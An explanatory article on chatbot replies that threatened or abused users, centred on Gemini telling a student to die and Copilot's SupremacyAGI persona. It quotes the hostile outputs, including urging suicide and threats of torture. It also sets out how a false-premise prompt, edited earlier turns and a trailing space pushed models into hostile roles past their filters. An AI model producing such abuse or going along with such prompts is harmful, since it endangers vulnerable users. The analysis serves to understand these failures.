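# Alarming chatbot outputs that were never traced to a cause

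## What counts as an unexplained alarming output

An alarming output is a chatbot reply that threatens, abuses or urges harm, and that the user did not plainly ask for. Several have made the news, and in some of those cases the company issued a sentence or two and then published nothing more. Four such episodes stand out. *Microsoft Copilot has alternate ‘god-like’ persona* recounts that in February 2024 Microsoft's assistant Copilot, answering as a persona called SupremacyAGI, claimed to have hacked into "the global network". In November 2024 Google's Gemini told a graduate student to die, and Google described the message to CBS News as an example of the "non-sensical responses" language models sometimes give. In summer 2025 Gemini got stuck in loops of insulting itself, and in one it repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously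 optimistic*. In January and February 2026 the assistant Yuanbao, from the Chinese company Tencent, insulted users who had asked it to correct code or make a New Year picture.

The companies mostly presented these replies as exceptions that revealed no wider fault. In their view, each was either a fluke or the work of a user who set out to get it. No later public explanation has confirmed or refuted this for any of the four. The lack of an explanation may support the companies' view, or it may only mean that nobody investigated or that nobody published their findings.

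### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model's context is all the text it receives before it replies. This includes the user's latest message, earlier turns of the conversation, any files or search results the software has fetched, and usually a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer that the user does not see. So a user who publishes a whole conversation may be publishing only part of the model's input.

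From the context the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). After "peanut butter and", in the example from Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, "jelly" gets a higher probability than "shoelace". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with each token's probability depending on everything before it:

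$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{context}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Developers want the random draw because a program that always took the most likely word would give less creative answers. Google explains that, as a result, the same prompt will not necessarily get the same reply twice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one common way developers limit the draw, called top-p sampling, in which the software chooses only from the most likely words whose probabilities together reach a threshold (typically 0.99 or 0.999).

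Under such a limit, a rare reply produced by chance will seldom depend on one absurd word from the bottom of the list. It is more likely to come from a run of mildly unlikely choices. Eight in a row, each with a chance of one in ten, have a combined probability of 1 in 100 million. Each chosen word joins the context, so a hostile opening tends to make a hostile continuation more likely, and a fluent paragraph of abuse may need only a few unlikely choices at the start.

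Separate safety filters then check the finished text. According to a Google page last updated in July 2024, the Gemini app drafts several versions of a reply, checks each against its policy guidelines, ranks those that pass and shows the user the highest-scoring one. If the app still worked that way in November, the message telling a student to die passed the check and either ranked above any harmless drafts or had none to compete with. Both possibilities are hard to explain by a single unlucky random sample. But the page is a simplified description for the public, and Google may not have run every step on every reply, so it gives only some reason to doubt that explanation.

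An alarming reply can start at any of these stages. Other chatbot failures, not all of them alarming, show how:

- At the context stage, a software update in July 2025 fed outdated instructions to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to the developers' apology in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.
- Training can distort the probabilities themselves. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' growing fondness for goblin metaphors to a reward that the company had used, without noticing the effect, in training a "Nerdy" personality.
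- The sampling step can break. When ChatGPT produced nonsense in February 2024, OpenAI found a bug in the step that picks the numbers standing for tokens.
- A filter can miss. Google's overview calls this a "false negative": an inappropriate response that appears despite the guidelines.

A screenshot is rarely enough to identify the cause of an alarming output. Gibberish hints at a problem in the sampling step, but a fluent insult could come from hidden instructions, training or chance in sampling. In every case, any filter in place also failed to stop the output.

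### Chance, provocation and systematic causes

The candidate explanations fall into three kinds. A chance output is a reply so improbable that rerunning the same conversation would almost never reproduce it. A provoked output is one the user deliberately elicited. A systematic cause is a condition in training, configuration or software that makes such replies recur whenever it holds. Under the edge-case reading, the output was either chance or provoked, and there was no systematic cause.

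Tencent's January statement is the clearest claim that an alarming output happened by chance. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reports that the company called the insults a rare malfunction unrelated to anything the user did. Google's "non-sensical" remark about the 2024 message also suggests chance, though less clearly. In its *Policy guidelines*, Google argues more generally that holding Gemini to its rules is "tricky" because language models are probabilistic.

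A Microsoft spokesperson said that Copilot's disturbing replies came from a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". Colin Fraser, whose conversation with Copilot about suicide was among the examples, denied using any trick, according to Fortune's *Microsoft investigating harmful AI powered chatbot* (2024). Microsoft's explanation fits the SupremacyAGI replies better, because users shared a ready-made prompt that told Copilot its new name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required people to worship it.

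Even there, if users provoked the reply, we know who set it off, but we still don't know why a commercial assistant would accept the premise and build threats on it, or whether some milder, innocent wording would have had the same effect. A prompt that works for one user after another is also a condition under which the reply recurs.

The 2025 loops are a different case because Google did not treat them as a fluke. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product work on Google's AI, called them "an annoying infinite looping bug", and a bug is a systematic cause. Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders* reported that a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said a permanent fix was on the way. Google never publicly identified the bug.

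When a chatbot sends very many replies, chance is a more plausible explanation for an alarming one than intuition suggests. Suppose a certain alarming reply has a 1 in 100 million chance of appearing, and a service sends a billion replies a day. That reply would appear about ten times a day, yet testing before release would almost certainly miss it, since a test of 1,000 replies would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it even once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions daily.

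A systematic cause can produce the same pattern. One such cause is a rare trigger, an input condition that seldom occurs but makes the reply likely when it does, such as an unusual combination of topic, formatting and conversation length. Jones and colleagues assign each query an elicitation probability, the share of sampled replies to that query that show a given behaviour, and find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest values. The ten daily replies in the example could come from a billion conversations that all carry the same tiny risk, or from ten that happened to meet the trigger. Either way, each of the ten users sees one bizarre message, as does a journalist who hears about it.

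OpenAI's goblins are a mild, well-measured case of this. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Responses with that personality therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. A user who saw a single mention could not have known about this pattern.

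Software faults can be even harder to recognise. Three bugs degraded the replies of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in August and September 2025, and the company said the reports of the problem looked like "random, inconsistent degradation". One of the bugs could spoil one reply to a prompt but not the next reply to the same prompt. The bugs caused wrong characters and poor answers, not threats. But they show that failing to reproduce a strange reply is weak evidence that it was a fluke, at least when the person trying cannot see which software and hardware handled the original request.

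### Levels of explanation

Asking what caused an alarming output can mean asking what in the input triggered it, what in the model or the surrounding software turned that input into that text, or what in training produced the tendency. A correct answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

Outside research on distress in Google's models shows the difference. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks, many of them impossible number puzzles, and repeatedly told each model that its answer was wrong. Another model scored every response for frustration from 0 to 10. Gemma is a family of models that Google releases for anyone to download. The average score for its 27-billion-parameter version rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Over 70% of that version's eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or more, compared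 with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

That identifies repeated rejection as a trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) supports this with a control. In its version of the test, the system prompt told Gemma it could issue a command to delete itself. Gemma sometimes issued the command under repeated rejection, but never without it.

To examine the role of training, Soligo and colleagues studied Gemma and two rival models, Qwen and OLMo. They compared the base version of each, which has only learned to predict text, with the version its developer had trained further to act as an assistant. They gave both versions the neutral opening of a reply and let them continue it. The assistant version of Gemma introduced strong frustration in 6% of continuations, the base version in 2%, and the assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo in none. The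 later training therefore seems to have amplified the tendency in Gemma, while similar training reduced it in the other two models. The comparison doesn't show which examples or rewards had this effect.

The middle level is the least settled. Soligo and colleagues also retrained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers, which cut highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. Signs of negative emotion inside the model fell too, which suggests that the retraining changed more than the wording. This repair is useful, but it does not identify what produced the distress. The researchers call it a post-hoc fix and say that changes earlier in training would be better.

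For the four episodes, a trace is a public account that names a cause and gives evidence that removing it removes the behaviour. The Gemma work comes close in some respects, but it does not trace Gemini's loops because its comparison of base and assistant versions did not include Gemini. Still, given that work, "unexplained" is too strong a word for the Gemini episode if it suggests that nobody knows anything about it.

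When companies explain these outputs at all, they mostly point only to the input. Microsoft pointed to crafted prompts. Tencent blamed the February insult on abnormal output in "multi-turn interactions", according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). This suggests that the fault appears in longer exchanges, but doesn't explain why one would end in an obscenity. "Infinite looping" only describes the symptom. OpenAI's goblin account, by contrast, traces the behavior to a particular reward in training.

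### Choice of cases

Each of the four episodes has a documented exchange, a statement from the company, and, as of October 2026, no published account tracing the output to a cause. A company may still have found the cause and kept it private.

Two of these cases are also borderline examples of alarming output. Gemini's loops directed abuse at the chatbot itself rather than the user, and people who pasted in the SupremacyAGI prompt were at least inviting a strange reply. Both belong with the others because the replies went well beyond what users had plainly requested and the companies' explanations raise the same problem.

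The four cases are not a fair sample, because an alarming reply becomes a case only if the user notices it, keeps a record, posts it and finds an audience. The message to the student reached Reddit through his sister, according to Windows Central's *You are a stain on the universe. Please die*. The Yuanbao user posted screenshots and a screen recording, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026). Public registers rely on the same kinds of posts. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists only one report for its January Yuanbao entry, about screenshots from the social network RedNote. Its entry for Gemini's loops, *Incident 1173*, cites posts on X and Reddit and attributes the loops to a "bug", the word Kilpatrick used.

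This route favours short, quotable, shocking replies from famous products. A duller threat, or one sent to somebody who closes the window, leaves no public record. In the invented example above, the service would send about 3,650 such replies a year, and the public might hear of one. Viral cases are therefore very weak evidence of how often chatbots produce alarming outputs. These four cases also can't show how often companies explain such outputs, because the selection excluded any episode with a published trace, such as Grok's.

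## Gemini tells a student to die, November 2024

### The exchange

On 13 November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was getting homework help from Gemini while his sister Sumedha sat next to him. According to *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student*, he was asking about the difficulties older adults face in earning an income after retirement. Morales, in *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, says the conversation lasted about 20 prompts, a figure from the family's Reddit post. The Hindu (2024) describes a long, classroom-style conversation about elderly care and elder abuse, in which Gemini answered more or less normally until the end.

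By that point Reddy was pasting in assignment questions with their numbers and point values. His last message contained two true/false items and no request of his own. The first item was that nearly 10 million children in the United States live in a household headed by a grandparent, and that about 20% of them are growing up without their parents there. The second was that people's social networks begin to expand as they age. He had also pasted in stray text from the web page, namely the answer options run together as "TrueFalse", the heading "Question 16 (1 point)" and the word "Listen".

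The shared copy of the chat hides most of this message until the reader expands it, so Gemini at first seems to be responding only to a statement about grandparents. That may be why Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported only that the abuse came after the subject of parentless households.

An ordinary answer would have marked each statement true or false. Gemini instead produced 60 words that didn't mention the quiz, old age or homework. The reply began "This is for you, human" and ended "Please die. Please." Five sentences in between began "You are a" and called Reddy a waste, a burden, a drain, a blight and a stain, with the supposed harm widening from society to the universe.

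A list of parallel insults is easy to continue once it has started, so the least likely part of the output was probably the opening, where the model began to address a "human" instead of answering question 15. A good explanation has to account for those first few words.

The siblings were both "thoroughly freaked out", according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Sumedha worried that the same message could push someone who was alone and already considering self-harm to act on it. In an updated version of the story, Vidhay said the message had scared him for more than a day.

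The reply was genuine, although some readers suspected a fake. Screenshots are easy to forge, but Sumedha had also posted a link to the conversation on Google's site, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* still lists that link. Editing the page in a browser would have changed only what appeared on the user's own screen, not Google's copy. The fact-checking site Snopes looked into the claim on 19 November, and CIMPLE Explorer, a research database of fact checks, records its verdict as "credible". Google also accepted that Gemini had produced the reply. The reply could still have been provoked, since a shared chat may not show everything the model received.

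### Google's statements

Google called the reply "non-sensical". It told CBS News that the reply broke the company's policies and that "we've taken action to prevent similar outputs from occurring."

Google posted a rather different statement on X, writing that the matter appeared to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation" and that it was working to stop people sharing or continuing the chat "while we continue to investigate". Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* quotes the post. Information Age received almost the same text from a spokesperson.

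Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* has the fullest version of Google's response. It quoted Google's statement about "non-sensical" responses and paraphrased the company as saying that an investigation had found an isolated incident and no systemic problem. It also reported that Google could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit an inappropriate response.

The dates of Google's statements don't confirm the order their wording suggests, in which Google investigated, then acted, then announced what it had found. The Hindu quoted the "non-sensical" statement at 2:10 p.m. Indian time on 15 November, which was 8:40 a.m. in London. Neither Tom's Guide nor Information Age dates the "isolated incident" statement. On X, Google referred to "these responses" and to the "continuation" of the chat, so it seems to have been replying to people who were continuing the chat on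 15 November and posting the further abuse they got. If so, Google first told CBS News that it had taken action, and later told users on X that it was still investigating. The Fox Business account very probably comes last, because by then the investigation had a result.

Google announced a remedy without naming a cause. A company can do this in good faith, for instance by tightening the filter that checks finished replies. But a tighter filter works equally well whether the output arose by chance, was provoked or had a systematic cause, so outsiders can't infer from the remedy why the model wrote the text.

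The reply can be both "non-sensical" and "isolated" if language models occasionally produce bizarre replies and this was one of those times. "Specific to this conversation" is harder to reconcile with chance, because a chance output could have appeared in anyone's chat. If something in Reddy's chat made the reply likelier, then it had a trigger, and the same input might produce the same result for someone else. Google may have meant only that it had found no similar replies elsewhere, which would describe how often such replies occur and leave the cause open.

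The finding of no systemic problem is ambiguous in the same way. Google may have searched its records for similar replies and found none, or it may have worked out what went wrong and seen that the fault was confined to one chat. The second reading fits badly with Google's admission that it couldn't rule out a malicious attempt, because if it knew the cause, it would also know whether the user had supplied it. Google could presumably see much more of the model's input than the public could, so if it still couldn't rule out a trick, either its records were incomplete or it had not identified the cause. More likely, Google looked for other cases and didn't find them. That result is useful, but such a search can easily miss a trigger that few users encounter.

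Google told CBS News that the reply was nonsense produced by chance, but in its comments to Fox Business, it did not rule out that a user had provoked the reply. Either would make the reply an edge case, but the two explanations conflict, because a reply that a user has engineered makes sense once the whole input is visible. CBS News later asked Google specifically whether somebody could manipulate Gemini into such a response, and Google did not answer.

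The word "non-sensical" describes the message poorly, because the message was fluent, well organised and addressed to one reader. It was out of place only as an answer to a quiz. The siblings also objected to the word, saying it played down how dangerous the message could be.

Google's published guidelines, quoted by The Hindu, include a general warning that Gemini may break the rules, "especially in response to challenging prompts". A challenging prompt usually means one that tests the limits of the rules, which a true/false question about grandparents does not do. The question might qualify if Google also meant confusing or badly formatted input, but the company never publicly made that connection.

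Several facts that would have helped outsiders are missing from all of these statements:

- which version of Gemini wrote the reply. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* thought it was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model in the family, but only as an impression
- what Gemini received besides the visible messages
- whether the safety filter scored the reply as acceptable, or never checked it
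- whether engineers ran the conversation again, and what they got
- what the "action" was

Google's promise to disable sharing is one of the few claims that outsiders could check. HotHardware's *Google Gemini Goes Evil, Tells Student ‘You’re A Burden, Please Die’* noted that the conversation was still up on Google's website, and Windows Central was still directing readers to it about a week after the exchange. Google may have blocked only the continuation of the conversation, or disabled sharing later. The delay was useful because the shared page was the only evidence outsiders could examine for themselves.

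### What other users got from the shared chat

Anyone who opened the shared link could carry on the conversation from where Reddy had left it. PPC Land, a news site for the online marketing trade, collected what happened next from posts on X. A user called Snazzah answered the abuse with "But I don't want to". Gemini replied that it understood, but that Snazzah's death would be "best for everyone". Kol Tregaskes, who shared the screenshots, showed another draft that included the words "Just do it". (At the time the Gemini app let users look at several drafts of a reply.)

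PPC Land is inconsistent about how many drafts were hostile. It reports in one place that all three contained harmful content before Gemini switched to a message with crisis resources, and in another that the third draft was the crisis message. In both versions, at least two drafts were hostile.

This looks like a successful repeat of the original failure, but it isn't one. Let $c$ stand for everything Gemini had received when it first turned on Reddy, $a$ for the abusive reply and $u$ for the new message. To find out whether the first reply was a fluke, we need to know

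$$P(\text{hostile reply} \mid c).$$

The people who continued the chat were sampling from

$$P(\text{hostile reply} \mid c, a, u).$$

The first probability might be one in 100 million and the second one in two, because by then the context contains a long passage in which the assistant tells the user to die. Snazzah's message, "But I don't want to", strengthened this effect. It only makes sense as an answer to a demand, so it makes the model more likely to insist on the demand or withdraw it.

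A thread on Google's developer forum, *LearnLM Becomes Toxic If Its Previous Responses Are Edited to Be Toxic*, shows the effect in isolation. A user of LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, rewrote the model's earlier replies to be insulting, then typed a neutral "Understood". LearnLM's unedited reply was "Die. Just die already." The model continued the insults even though the user had written the first ones.

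A proper replay would delete the abusive reply, resend Reddy's last message to the same version of the model, and repeat this many times. The continued chats can't replace that, but they do show that, at least in this conversation, the filter was either very weak or not operating, and that the fault lasted longer than one reply. If the abusive reply had slipped past a working filter by bad luck, the filter should have caught most of the follow-ups, which were just as explicit. But it let through at least two drafts urging suicide in answer to a single message.

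A user on X called sasuke_420 wrote that the hostile responses appeared "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space". A trailing space is a blank typed after the last character of a message. It is invisible to the user, but it changes what the model receives. Many systems encode a space and the word after it as one token. A trailing space has no word after it, so it is often encoded as a separate token, which slightly changes the context and the probabilities the model computes from it.

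*Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test*, another thread on Google's forum, suggests that such a small change can matter. It describes using a much later model, Gemini 3 Flash, to mark the objects in a photograph. The temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are drawn, was set to zero, so the model should have picked the most likely token each time. Three neighbouring items out of about 156 suddenly went missing in 80% of the runs, though this had never happened in 15 to 20 earlier runs with what looked like the same prompt. The thread attributes the difference to one trailing space. Both the task and the model differed from Reddy's, and leaving out objects is very different from telling someone to die, but the test makes it believable that an invisible character could switch a model from one kind of answer to another.

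It is unclear exactly what sasuke_420 did. If he resent Reddy's last message with a space after it, and without the abusive reply in the context, that was close to a replay, and a result of "pretty often" would be strong evidence against chance. If he put the space after a follow-up message, he only learned that a space makes an already hostile conversation a little more hostile. PPC Land describes this as a "technical investigation" that multiple users verified, but it gives no counts and no comparison with messages that lacked the space.

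He also wrote that waiting a short time or switching to another account "seems to fix things right up", which PPC Land took to mean that the hostile replies stopped. Google said it was changing something around then, and the change could have reached some accounts before others. Large services also often run slightly different software for different groups of users, which could explain why switching accounts helped. Or the hostile replies could have been random. If they came in, say, a third of attempts, a few harmless replies in a row after any change would look like a fix. Someone could have distinguished these explanations by alternating between accounts and counting the hostile replies.

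### Proposed causes

Niusha Shafiabady, a computational intelligence researcher at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that Gemini had not answered the question and had instead produced content "based on the theme of the conversation, which was negative". A reader commenting under Morales's article suggested more specifically that the model was perhaps giving an example of what an abuser might say to an elderly person, but without quotation marks or an introduction. The transcript partly supports this, since Reddy had asked about elder abuse and an abuser could plausibly call an old person a "burden on society". However, nobody had asked for an example at that point, and the last message was about grandparents and social networks. The opening fits even worse, because an abusive carer would be very unlikely to call an old woman "human". The theme may well have made insults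 more likely, but it doesn't explain who seems to be speaking, or to whom.

Science fiction explains the speaker better. Hostile machines in films often address people as "human" and express contempt for the whole species. HotHardware compared the reply to Agent Smith, the program in *The Matrix* that regards humanity as a disease. The conversation also resembles such a story, in which a user makes one dull demand after another until the machine turns hostile. A language model trained on many such stories could have learned the pattern and continued it.

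Another version of the imitation theory is that Gemini imitated internet forums rather than films, since people who paste their homework into forums often get insulted. In *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die*, a member of Google's developer forum argued that the stray text showed the questions came from an online test and that Gemini had responded to cheating. Nothing public establishes that Reddy broke any rule. The reply doesn't support the theory either, because someone angry about cheating would mention it, whereas Gemini's insults didn't mention it and could apply to anyone.

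Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, gave Information Age a more general explanation that covers both versions. He said that much of human communication is formulaic, and that machines have become good at producing the formulas without deeply understanding what they are writing. The reply does look formulaic, and imitation explains where its words came from. But imitation also accounts for everything else a chatbot writes, including the 20 or so good answers before this one, so it doesn't explain why the model produced these words at question 15.

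Malformed input could explain why the reply came when it did. The last message contained two statements, no instruction and several scraps of a web page, and it would puzzle a human reader too. If no continuation is clearly right, the model's probabilities may spread over many odd ones, making an odd opening more likely than usual. The trailing-space report fits this explanation, since text copied from a web page often ends in a space. But Reddy had already pasted in questions with their numbers and point values and received normal answers. Very many students presumably paste quiz pages into chatbots too, often with the text of a "Listen" button included. If such text were enough to make a chatbot tell a user to die, many others should have received similar replies. A confusing prompt is also more likely to produce a confused answer than a venomous one. Malformed input may have contributed,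 but probably only in combination with something rarer.

Some people, including a reader who commented under Morales's article, took "Listen" as evidence that Reddy had played Gemini audio instructions that the transcript did not show. A more ordinary explanation is that the word was copied from a quiz page. Such pages often have a button that reads the question aloud, and copying the page copies the button's label. Hidden instructions could still have come by another route, such as a file or a Gem, which is a customised version of Gemini that carries instructions written by the user. Reddy denies doing anything to incite the response. The visible transcript can't settle the matter, because hidden instructions wouldn't appear in it. A hoaxer would have had to work through a long run of questions about ageing first, which makes a hoax seem laborious but doesn't rule it out.

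This is the only theory that Google could have tested in minutes if it had kept the full input, so it is odd that the company said it could not rule out a malicious attempt. The press office may have been wording the statement carefully, or Google may not have had a complete record.

Others suspected that an outsider had poisoned the training data by planting text on the web for Google to collect, hoping that a certain phrase would later trigger the abuse. Almost the only evidence for this is that the reply sounds written for effect. Nobody has identified a planted passage or a trigger phrase. The possible triggers in Reddy's message are all ordinary quiz text, and a trigger that common would have produced many identical replies. A rarer trigger, such as an unusual invisible character, could explain why that didn't happen, but there is no sign of one in the public record.

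The remaining explanation is chance, which requires nothing unusual in the transcript. It gains some support from the large number of replies Gemini sends and from the lack of similar reports by other students who pasted in quizzes that autumn. Shafiabady also leaned towards chance. She saw "nothing really special" in the blunder from an algorithmic point of view, called the software a black box and told users to expect more such errors. The main evidence against chance is the trailing-space report, which would be close to decisive if it described a true replay but is otherwise weak. The filter's repeated failure also counts against a pure accident, but only for the filter's part in the episode.

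The most likely explanation seems to be that a long conversation on a grim subject and a message with no clear request made a strange opening less improbable than usual, random sampling happened to produce one, and Gemini continued with stock phrases about machines and humans. This is a guess, and it omits the most important number, which is the probability of such an opening under those conditions. If it was still one in 100 million, Google's description of the episode was about right, but if it was closer to one in a hundred, Gemini had a fault that other users could encounter.

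These theories all concern the model, and none explains why the filter missed the reply. Walsh found the filter's failure the most worrying part. He told Information Age that Google had put a lot of effort into stopping its tools from producing harmful text, and they still produced it. He blamed a commercial race in which companies release products before they have solved such problems. Neither he nor Shafiabady claimed to have tested Gemini, so their comments are informed opinions about systems of this type. Perhaps the filter was less strict because the conversation was about abuse, and a useful assistant has to be able to write unpleasant things about that subject. Or perhaps it screened for slurs and graphic violence, and the reply contained neither. Either would be a systematic weakness in the filter, even if the model's reply was a fluke.

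### Evidence that would separate them

With the original model and the full input, Google could have measured a good deal without waiting for the reply to recur. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text that somebody hands to it. Engineers can feed in Reddy's conversation followed by "This is for you, human" and read off how likely the model considered each word. They can then change one thing in the conversation and compare:

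$$R = \frac{P(\text{opening} \mid \text{original conversation})}{P(\text{opening} \mid \text{edited conversation})}$$

If $R$ is about 1, their change made no difference, whereas an $R$ of 1,000 would mean that it mattered. The model could have turned hostile in many other words, so they would also want to sample whole replies from each version and count the abusive ones. Different theories of the cause predict different results from these tests.

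| Proposed cause | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Example of abuse | Replace the questions on elder abuse with questions on pensions | Hostile openings become much rarer |
| Imitation of fiction or forums | Keep the topic, but make the user's messages fewer and more conversational | Hostile openings become much rarer |
| Malformed input | Retype the last message cleanly, without "Listen" or a trailing space | Hostile openings become much rarer |
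| Hidden instructions | Compare the stored input with the shared page and delete anything extra | Extra text exists, and the hostility disappears with it |
| Poisoned training data | Put the suspected trigger into unrelated conversations | The same abuse appears there |
| Chance | Make each of the changes above in turn | The opening is extremely improbable throughout |

The results could also point to more than one cause. If removing the abuse questions and cleaning up the last message each cut the probability of the reply by a factor of 30, both would be part of the cause, and searching for a single one would be misleading.

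Outsiders could do only a rough version of this test. In 2024 they could send the visible transcript to the same family of models through Google's developer API, but without the app's system prompt or filter, and without being certain of the version. A hostile reply would have shown that the visible text was enough to produce one, though failing to get one would have meant little. Google has replaced its models several times since then, so even this rough test may no longer be possible on the model that wrote to Reddy.

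### No later account from Google

Tom's Guide reported that Google was working to identify the root cause, but in the statement it quoted, Google promised only to "continue to investigate". The investigation result that Fox Business received did not include a cause. As of October 2026, Google has not publicly explained the cause.

Later coverage mostly repeats the first week's reports. Pplware's *Gemini insultou estudante e pediu-lhe que morresse*, a retelling on a Portuguese technology site, notes that Google's explanation never identified the technical cause. The AI Incident Database has two news reports on the case and no findings. Its automatic classification lists the responsible entity as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional", but these labels reflect how the press presented the event, not what happened inside Gemini. In the thread about the viral post on Google's own developer forum,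 users argue with one another and the company doesn't reply.

The episode came up again after Joel Gavalas sued Google in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026 over the suicide of his son Jonathan in October 2025. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the complaint alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into delusions over several weeks and then encouraged him to kill himself. Gadget Review's *Father Sues Google, Claiming Gemini Replaced Reality for Son* described Gemini's message to Reddy as an explicit warning that Google had received nearly a year earlier.

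Google defended Gemini's conduct in Jonathan's case in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, writing that its models generally perform well in such conversations but "are not perfect". The two cases probably have different causes. Reddy got a sudden outburst in the middle of a quiz, whereas the complaint describes a long relationship with a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that gradually went wrong. Still, a court could order Google to hand over what it learned in November 2024 if the plaintiff can show that it is relevant to what the company knew. By April 2026 the case had not reached that stage, and Google had not filed an answer.

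## Microsoft Copilot's threats and taunts, February 2024

Outsiders had much more evidence about Copilot's threats in February 2024 than about Gemini's hostile message to Reddy nine months later, because users published the prompts that led to the threats and many other people tried them. Nobody outside Google knows everything Gemini had received when it produced the message to Reddy.

Three kinds of exchange with Copilot circulated in the last week of February 2024. Some users pasted in the SupremacyAGI prompt. Others asked Copilot to avoid emojis for the sake of their health, and it used them anyway and then turned hostile. The data scientist Colin Fraser asked Copilot whether he should end his life, and it argued both for and against it. Microsoft gave one explanation for all of these exchanges, which fits some much better than others.

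### The SupremacyAGI prompt

The prompt spread from a Reddit post that invited people to send it to Bing and report what they got. Microsoft had renamed its Bing chatbot Copilot the previous November, but some users still called it Bing. In Neowin's version, the prompt opens with "Can I still call you Bing?" The user then complains about the chatbot's new name, SupremacyAGI, and about being legally required to answer its questions and worship it, and would rather the two of them were "equals and friends". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that could match people at almost any mental task.

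Neither the name nor the law was real. Read literally, the message asks permission to use an old name, so a sensible reply would have said yes and corrected the false claims. Copilot often refused. In one exchange in Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI*, it insisted on the new name and called itself "your superior and your master". The user answered that he wasn't comfortable with worship and asked what would happen if he disobeyed. Copilot then threatened to monitor him, hunt him down with drones and cyborgs, and torture him or erase his memories.

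Other replies started more gently. Thalen, in *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’*, quotes one in which Copilot let the user keep using its old name if they respected its authority. The threats came only after the user declined to worship it, so the user's second message mattered as well as the pasted prompt.

Copilot took some of its material from the prompt and made up the rest. The prompt included a legal duty, for which Copilot invented a statute, the "Supremacy Act of 2024", with penalties that included prison and a brain implant. Copilot also gave the user a sentence of praise to repeat, which built on the prompt's reference to worship. The drones, torture and punishment in Copilot's replies were not in the prompt.

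### How a false premise sets a role

Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a language model first learns to continue a text as its apparent author would. After being trained as an assistant, it can still write in other voices, and its input affects which one it uses.

The SupremacyAGI prompt could be a message from a confused or joking user to an ordinary assistant, which would correct the user. It also reads like a line from a story in which a machine has taken power and refuses a nervous citizen's request for a small exception. The prompt contains no instruction to pretend. It mentions the name and the law in passing, as things both sides already know, so Copilot has to either dispute them or continue as though they were true.

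In a simplified picture, the model's reply is a mixture over possible roles $r$, given the context $c$:

$$P(\text{reply} \mid c) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid c)\, P(\text{reply} \mid r, c)$$

Suppose the prompt leaves a chance of one in five that the reply comes out in the tyrant's voice. The words "My name is SupremacyAGI" might have a probability of 0.3 in that voice and 0.0001 in the assistant's. Once those words are in the context, the probability that the rest will follow in the tyrant's voice is

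$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.999$$

These numbers are invented, and a real model doesn't keep a list of roles, but they show how a prompt that mostly gets a polite answer can sometimes get a thoroughly hostile one, with little in between. The reports roughly fit that pattern. Garrison Lovely, who posted some of the most widely shared replies, wrote that he needed "a few tries" to reproduce the persona. An IBTimes UK reporter got a courteous reply saying that no worship was necessary (*Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells*), though Microsoft may already have changed something by then.

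SupremacyAGI was probably a character that Copilot made up in response to the prompt. Press coverage often called it an alter ego, which implied that the prompt had revealed a second personality already present in Copilot. At least one user got the same domineering behaviour after changing the name in the prompt to SupremeOverlordAGI, which suggests that the prompt's premise caused the behaviour and that the model would make up a character to fit any grand name.

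Web search may have affected some of the replies. In a product description from the same month, Microsoft (2024) says the model receives the user's prompt, recent conversation, top search results and a "metaprompt", the company's term for a system prompt. Once screenshots of SupremacyAGI had spread, a search on the name could have returned accounts of a chatbot demanding worship, which the model would have received before replying. Reporters at the technology site Futurism asked Copilot who SupremacyAGI was. According to Tuzara Post's *Users Say Microsoft's AI Has Alternate Personality as Godlike Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), which reprints their article, Copilot described an all-knowing being and added that this was "a playful exploration, not a factual account". Copilot may have made this up from the name alone. If search results did contribute, people who tried the prompt late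 in the week were running a different test from those who tried it first, because earlier users' posts were helping to shape the replies.

### The emoji exchanges

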